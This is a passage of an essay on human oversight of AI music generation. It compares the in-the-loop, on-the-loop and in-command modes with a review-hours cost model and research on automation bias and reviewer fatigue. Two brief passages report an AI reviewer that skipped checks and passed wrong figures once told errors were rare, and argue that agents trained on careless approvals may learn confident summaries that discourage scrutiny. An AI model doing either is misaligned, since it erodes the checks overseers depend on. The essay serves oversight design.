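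Contracts can address some of the concealment. The broadcaster could require every supplier to guarantee that it has disclosed any use of AI, and to pay the costs if that turns out to be false. This puts the risk on the person who knows how the music was made. But such a guarantee is worth little if the supplier has no money or hasn't given its real name, so the supervisor should also ask for early demos and separate tracks before she pays.

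Collective action can do more about the imbalance of power. GEMA, the German society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, won a case against Suno in Munich (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). The court found that Suno had broken copyright law by training its generator on unlicensed songs, according to *Human Songwriters Just Won a Landmark Case Against AI Music* (Brown, 2026). A songwriter acting alone would have had to pay for that case herself. The ruling doesn't bind the US courts hearing the other cases against Suno, but it puts GEMA in a much stronger position to negotiate a licence.

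An organisation that negotiates collectively may accept terms that some of its members dislike. A collecting society could license every member's songs for training because most members want the money, leaving the minority unable to refuse. The collective agreement could prevent this by letting each songwriter choose whether to opt in, while the organisation would still negotiate the fee and pay for enforcement.

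A union agreement could help the television composer in a similar way. If every union composer had the same minimum fee and the same right to refuse generated textures, the broadcaster couldn't get a cheaper score by asking another member. It could still hire someone outside the union or buy library tracks, so the agreement would need to cover those cases too.

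## What each mode costs and what it catches

The modes differ in what they catch and how much human time they take. A union agreement can set rules for thousands of scores that its negotiators never hear, but it can't correct a wrong note in any of them. A composer can correct the note, but only in music she has time to listen to. The software in a hotel lobby can check every song and call a person for only a few.

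### The modes side by side

| Measure | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per piece | At least the length of the piece, for every candidate | A few seconds on average, because a person hears only a small share | Almost none, though one decision may take weeks |
| Delay | The music waits for the person | None, unless an alarm goes off | None during generation, but people need time to agree a new rule |
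| Pieces covered | As many as the person can hear | All those the software checks | Every piece in a given use, including those never made |
| When someone can correct an error | Before anyone else hears it | During playback, or earlier if the system works ahead | Before generation, by refusing, or later, by withdrawing |
| Visible errors | A wrong note, a dull verse, the wrong mood | Whatever the detectors measure, and patterns across many pieces | Effects on pay, consent, rights and the range of music on offer |
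| Whose interests the overseer represents | Usually the user's own | The operator's, and the listeners' if they can complain | Those of whoever has the power, such as a label or a union |

A songwriter who hears every bar will notice a chord she dislikes, but she has little reason to check whether the song contains another songwriter's melody. That songwriter depends on someone else to check, such as a platform that compares new songs with a catalogue or a collecting society that can go to court.

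*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) separates real-time monitoring from periodic review of logs and audits. A sound engineer can mute a bad passage while it plays. A manager who reads last week's complaints can prevent a repeat, but the guests have already heard the passage.

Someone who oversees a system from further away sees more of it in less detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, a role close to being in command. That person might see that complaints about a playlist have doubled but would have to ask someone who had heard it what was wrong.

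### A simple cost model

Two formulas are enough for a rough comparison:

review hours = tracks reviewed × minutes per track ÷ 60

missed problems = all problems − problems that are in the reviewed tracks and that reviewers recognise

Suppose a background-music service makes 1,000 three-minute tracks a day. Ten have a problem, such as a threat in the lyrics or a copied melody, and reviewers recognise 80% of the problems they hear. The service could review every track, or only the 50 its detectors flag, which include seven of the ten with problems.

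It could also withdraw from one use, such as music for gyms, that accounts for 200 of the tracks and five of the problems. That would leave 800 tracks with five problems. Reviewers would then hear 40 flagged tracks, which would contain, on average, 3.5 of those five problems.

| Arrangement | Tracks made | Tracks reviewed | Review hours a day | Problems caught by reviewers | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
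| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Review flagged tracks | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Withdraw from one use, then review flagged tracks | 800 | 40 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Withdrawal catches almost as many problems as full review and takes a twenty-fifth of the time. But the gyms lose 200 tracks a day, 195 of which have nothing wrong with them.

Reviewing every track catches 2.4 more problems a day than reviewing only flagged tracks, but takes 47.5 more hours, so finding each extra problem takes almost 20 hours of listening. Lijo (2026) calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost in *Counting the Bandages*. Full review is worthwhile only if a missed problem would cost more than 20 hours of a reviewer's time. An unauthorised copy of a singer's voice might easily cost that much, but a dull bridge would not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly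 recommends stricter oversight for automated decisions that pose a high risk to people and accepts lighter oversight for other decisions.

The cost model leaves out good tracks that reviewers reject by mistake. If reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of the good tracks they heard, full review would lose about 50 a day and flagged review about two.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 tracks a day, that difference would be 96 tracks, or almost five hours of listening.

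### Rare problems are easier to miss

The cost model assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of problems however rare they are, but radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. Half of the test cases showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases screened showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. When six of them later read the same test cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

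The music service also has problems in 1% of its tracks. If its reviewers recognise only 70% of these problems during full review, they miss three a day instead of two. Problems make up 14% of the flagged tracks, so reviewers might still recognise 80% of them there. Full review would then catch only 1.4 more problems a day than flagged review, and each additional problem would take nearly 34 hours to find.

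Inattention may explain much of this effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls and occasionally checked whether they were thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. Both studies tested looking rather than listening, and the hospital and laboratory work differed in more than how common cancer was. Still, much background music is meant to be easy to ignore, which probably makes it harder for a reviewer to stay attentive hours into a shift.

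Planting known problems among the tracks could keep reviewers alert. Five planted tracks a day would take 15 minutes to review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 searches with a known target to 250 ordinary ones, and told people after each added search where the target was. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary searches. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added searches. A service that planted only threatening lyrics might therefore help its reviewers catch threats but not copied melodies.

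### When reviewers see the software's verdict

Automation bias can undo much of the benefit of full review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

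Suppose the music service reviews all 1,000 tracks but shows its reviewers the detectors' verdicts. The reviewers recognise 80% of the seven flagged problems, or 5.6. If they recognise only 20% of the three problems the detectors missed, they catch 0.6 more. The service pays for 50 hours of listening and still misses 3.8 problems, compared with 4.4 when reviewers hear only the flagged tracks.

The effect is sometimes much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of pathology images with AI advice. In 38 of these assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to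 make the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Hiding the verdict achieves little if reviewers know that every track they receive was flagged. The service could mix the 50 flagged tracks with 50 random unflagged ones, which would double the listening time to five hours.

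The random tracks would also help the service estimate how much its detectors miss. With three problems among 950 unflagged tracks, reviewers would find about four such problems in a month. But only about 7% of the mixed tracks would have a problem, so reviewers might become less alert.

### Problems that take knowledge to recognise

A single recognition rate also hides differences between types of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted.

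At the music service, a threat in plain English may be as easy to catch as a misspelled number. An insulting use of a sacred melody might need a reviewer who knows the tradition. If the ten problems were split evenly between these two kinds and Beck and colleagues' rates applied, reviewing every track would miss 4.4 problems a day, while flagged review would miss about six. Hiring one reviewer with the right knowledge might then help more than hiring several without it.

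The work required to reject an output can also affect how often reviewers do so. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, including fewer unnecessary ones. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no consistent effect. If a music reviewer has to give the bar number, a reason and a replacement before rejecting a track, she may let more doubtful tracks through.

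Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of the 71 cases where it passed the automated checks. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

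Reviewers fixed half of the hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the one with the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that one obvious failure may not keep reviewers careful for long.

### Reviewers without time, authority or practice

A reviewer may recognise a problem and still be unable to do anything about it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where reviewers lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that productivity targets can reward people for accepting output quickly. A reviewer with a quota of 160 three-minute tracks in an eight-hour shift has no time to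 replay a suspicious line.

Lijo offers a formula for the effect of hurrying:

chance of finding a problem = 1 − e^(−V/k)

V is the time spent checking, and k is the average time it takes to find a problem that is there. If a three-minute check has an 80% chance of finding the problem, k is about 1.86 minutes, and a one-minute check has only a 42% chance. Reviewing all 1,000 tracks for a minute each would take 16.7 hours and miss almost six problems. The formula treats every minute of checking as equally useful, which is optimistic for music, because a person who hears only the first minute can't catch a threat in the last verse.

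Too much trust in a system can have the same effect as a quota. Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

Careful monitoring from a distance may be better than review that has become a formality. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps output provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing can happen without their approval. By that argument, a reviewer who listens closely to 50 flagged tracks may provide better oversight than a team that approves 1,000 out of habit.

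Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that keeps asking for approval tires its user, who stops reading the requests. She also gets less practice at the work, so she becomes worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on her careless approvals, it may learn to produce smooth, confident summaries that discourage questions.

This position paper draws on earlier research and users' own accounts, and it reports no new experiment. Its argument would still change the cost model, because the 80% catch rate could fall over time. If it fell to 60%, full review would miss four problems a day and flagged review would miss 5.8. A music producer who let an agent write the arrangements for a year might lose the ability to hear when two inner voices clash.

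Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also want to separate roles, so that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval. For example, a playlist manager who gets a bonus for each track released shouldn't review those tracks.

### How far these findings apply to music

All of this evidence comes from outside music, mainly from medicine, office work, programming and laboratory searches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. The findings apply best to questions about music that have a definite answer, such as whether a lyric contains a threat or whether a singer consented to a voice clone. The exact percentages probably won't carry over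 to music.

They apply much less well to taste. If a songwriter planned a minor chord but keeps the system's major one, she may have deferred to the software or preferred what she heard. A recognition rate is meaningless here because nobody can list the wrong chords in advance, and averaging listeners' preferences wouldn't produce such a list.

Broader research also suggests a difference between checking and creating. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance in decision tasks but did significantly better in content-creation tasks.

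*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI working together did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results.

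A musician's time may be better spent shaping the music than approving finished tracks, because composing is a creative task and reviewing is a decision task. However, these experiments measured performance, and a songwriter may want to write her own chorus even if the system's would score higher.

### Combining the modes

The following combinations are suggestions, and they would need trials with musicians.

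A songwriter could start by writing down the mood, the form and a chorus melody. She then uses the system one phrase at a time, which keeps her in the loop. After every five songs, she listens to them together, uses matching software to check for copied melodies, and adjusts the system's settings or the recordings it learns from. This puts her on the loop for her own version of the system. She also writes some songs without AI, and nobody can release a song until she agrees.

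If she gave up the phrase-by-phrase work, she could only accept or reject whole songs, even when the only problem was a bad second verse. Without the regular review, she might approve each song on its merits and not notice that four of the five have the same chord progression. If she were not in command, her publisher could release a rough demo or require her to use the system on every commission.

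A singer and a pianist might perform live with an agent that adds bass and drums. They can't approve every note, but the agent could wait for the pianist to press a foot pedal before starting each new section, which keeps the pianist in the loop for the form of the song. In rehearsal, both musicians set limits on how loudly and busily the agent plays. During the concert, the singer monitors it and can cut its sound with a switch. The two musicians also agree beforehand which songs they will play without it.

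Only one person, either the singer or the pianist, should be responsible for the switch during a given song. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. Two musicians concentrating on a difficult passage could easily do the same.

Without the pedal, the agent might start the last chorus while the singer was still improvising. Without monitoring and the switch, a bad bass line could continue until the next section, up to 64 seconds in a 32-bar section at 120 beats a minute. Without humans in command, a venue could require the agent on every song to avoid paying a drummer.

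**A background-music service** needs mostly on-the-loop oversight. Its staff set and test the detectors, then review 50 flagged tracks, 50 random ones and five planted ones each day. A person also has to approve every children's song with lyrics. With 20 of those a day, the staff have 125 tracks to review, or six and a quarter hours of listening, which two people could share with breaks. An executive whose pay doesn't depend on the number of tracks receives the results for each use of the service and can withdraw it from any use.

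If the service dropped the approval step for children's songs, a song that its detectors had wrongly passed would go straight to children. If it dropped the monitoring, nobody would check the other 980 tracks until listeners complained. If nobody were in command, reviewers could reject individual gym tracks but couldn't end gym use, the source of half the problems. At the rates in the cost model, about 800 problem tracks a year would still reach the gyms if reviewers checked only flagged tracks.
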